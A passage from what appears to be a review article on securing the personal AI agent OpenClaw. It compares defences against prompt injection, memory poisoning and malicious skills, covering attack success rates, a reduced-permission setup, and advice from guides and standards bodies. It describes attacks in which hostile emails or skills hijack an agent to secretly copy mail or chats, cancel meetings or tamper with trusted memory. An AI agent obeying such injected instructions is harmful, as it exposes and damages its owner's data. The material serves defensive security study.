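| MELON (reruns the task with the request hidden) | 18 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 52 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
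| PrivSep (separates reading from acting) | 1 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 37 of 60 | 52 of 60 |
| ZoneClaw | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 | 55 of 60 |

ClawGuard stopped every attempt to secretly copy an email but no attempts to secretly copy chats, apart from two that also failed without it. A defence that works very well against one attack may therefore do almost nothing against a similar one. Across four models, ZoneClaw reduced successful attacks from 372 of 480 to 6 of 480, and the agent completed the user's task in 458 trials.

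ZoneClaw also promoted every harmless fact in 30 trials and no malicious instruction in another 30. This suggests an agent can keep learning without asking its owner to approve every memory update. Requiring that approval was the main drawback of the file protection in *Your Agent, Their Asset*.

However, Ma and colleagues designed both the attacks and ZoneClaw, and had to adapt the competing defences to a kind of attack that some of them weren't built for. Attackers who knew how ZoneClaw worked also failed in all 30 attempts, but those attempts covered only one type of task. The prototype separates the processes through their instructions and tool lists, not through the operating system, so a malicious program inside a skill might still be able to edit the trusted memory directly.

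*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tested defences against harmful skills, mainly on Claude Code. AgentSpec, which filters actions using fixed rules, reduced the attack success rate from 47.7% to 29.4%, but the task completion score fell from 0.829 to 0.581. The paper's own defence, SkillSonar, reduced the attack success rate to 10.4% with a task completion score of 0.815. SkillSonar also reduced attack success on OpenClaw.

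In Goel's experiment, limiting the agent to a list of permitted tools ended unnecessary shell use, which had occurred in four of ten runs. Successful runs fell from seven to six, a difference that could easily be chance. Filtering hostile text worked less well, reducing unsafe runs from nine to five, and it added nearly 54 minutes of running time because the agent kept retrying.

Good defences don't have to slow an agent down much. The defences in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) raised the median response time from 420 to 468 milliseconds and lowered the average share of legitimate tasks completed from 93% to 89%.

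Most of these tests used a fixed set of attacks, but real attackers can adapt. In their review of OpenClaw, Jin and colleagues cite research that bypassed 12 defences with success rates above 90%, and conclude that no single defence is enough.

### The same agent with fewer rights

The agent that moved a meeting from 3 pm to 4 pm had full access to its user's mail, calendar, files and shell. She could set it up again on a separate machine with its own accounts and make these changes:

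| Connection | Rights removed | Rights kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Reading and deleting mail in her mailbox, and sending in her name | Reading messages she forwards to the agent's address, and writing drafts for her to send |
| Calendar | Access to her other calendars, and inviting new guests without approval | Reading and changing events on one shared calendar |
| Files | Access to everything outside one folder | Reading and changing copies in that folder, with older versions saved |
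| Shell | Running commands on her computer | Running commands on the separate machine, with a short list of outgoing connections |

An intermediary would hold the keys for mail and calendar, so that commands on the separate machine couldn't read them.

| Task | Result with fewer rights |
|---|---|
| Move the 3 pm meeting | Works if it is on the shared calendar |
| Save the plumber's invoice | Works if she forwards the email and shares the tax folder |
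| Summarise new mail overnight | Works only for forwarded messages |
| Answer a customer | The agent writes a draft, and she sends it |
| Rename a folder of receipts | Works on the copies |
| Sort or clean up her inbox | Fails |
| Search years of old mail | Fails |
| Compare prices online | Fails, unless she uses a second agent without private data |

This example hasn't been tested, but the remaining dangers are easier to list. A hostile email that she forwards could still make the agent cancel meetings or damage the copies in the folder, so Meta's Rule of Two would still require approval or another reliable check. But a hijacked agent could no longer read her old mail or write to her bank.

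Someone who mainly wants a clean inbox would find this arrangement useless. She could instead let the agent label and archive messages, if her mail service can allow that without also allowing it to delete or send them. This would expose all her mail to the agent, so limits on outgoing connections would matter more.

### What individuals can do and what products must do

In a June 2026 guide for people without technical training, Zheng and colleagues recommend running OpenClaw under a standard account instead of an administrator's, installing skills only from ClawHub, turning on the sandbox, backing up files before large changes, protecting keys, prepaying for model use, and waiting three to five days before installing updates that don't fix security problems. A companion skill applies some of the settings automatically.

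Prepayment is probably the easiest step to follow, because the service stops when the money runs out, even if the user forgets about it. Some of the other advice is weaker. The guide recommends storing keys in environment variables, but Goel found that an agent's commands could read them there. ClawHub has also hosted hundreds of malicious skills despite its scanning. Zheng and colleagues leave to future studies whether people follow the steps and whether the steps work.

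Microsoft's guidance is stricter, but it relies on tools that a company's IT department would manage to control logins, watch for unusual activity and stop sensitive files from leaving the company. Few individuals have these tools or would know how to respond to an alert. IMDA, Singapore's media and digital technology regulator, also warns that using OpenClaw safely takes careful setup and that users must be ready to add protections themselves.

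An individual can realistically use a spare computer, open a second email account and share only one calendar with the agent, but only OpenClaw's developers can rebuild it around CaMeL, and only a mail service can offer access to a single conversation. Developers and services can also protect people who never read a security guide, including anyone who paid a stranger to install the program.

Safer defaults also have a drawback, because users may turn off a protection that breaks the task they care about. A sandbox that stops the agent from saving an invoice in the right folder will annoy many people on the first day. Developers therefore need to make restricted access convenient, for example by letting the user share one folder during setup.

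Standards could help developers agree on what to build. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, recommends giving agents only the permissions they need and keeping access tokens away from the model, according to Kenney and colleagues. It also recommends running tools with the rights of the user who made the request. This last measure does little for a personal agent, which already has all its owner's rights.

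Kenney and colleagues discuss more general documents from NIST, the American standards agency. These classify attacks on AI systems and set out "zero trust", the principle that a system should check every request, even one from inside the network. Going by their description, the documents don't specify which permissions a personal agent should have or how a service should distinguish the agent from its owner.
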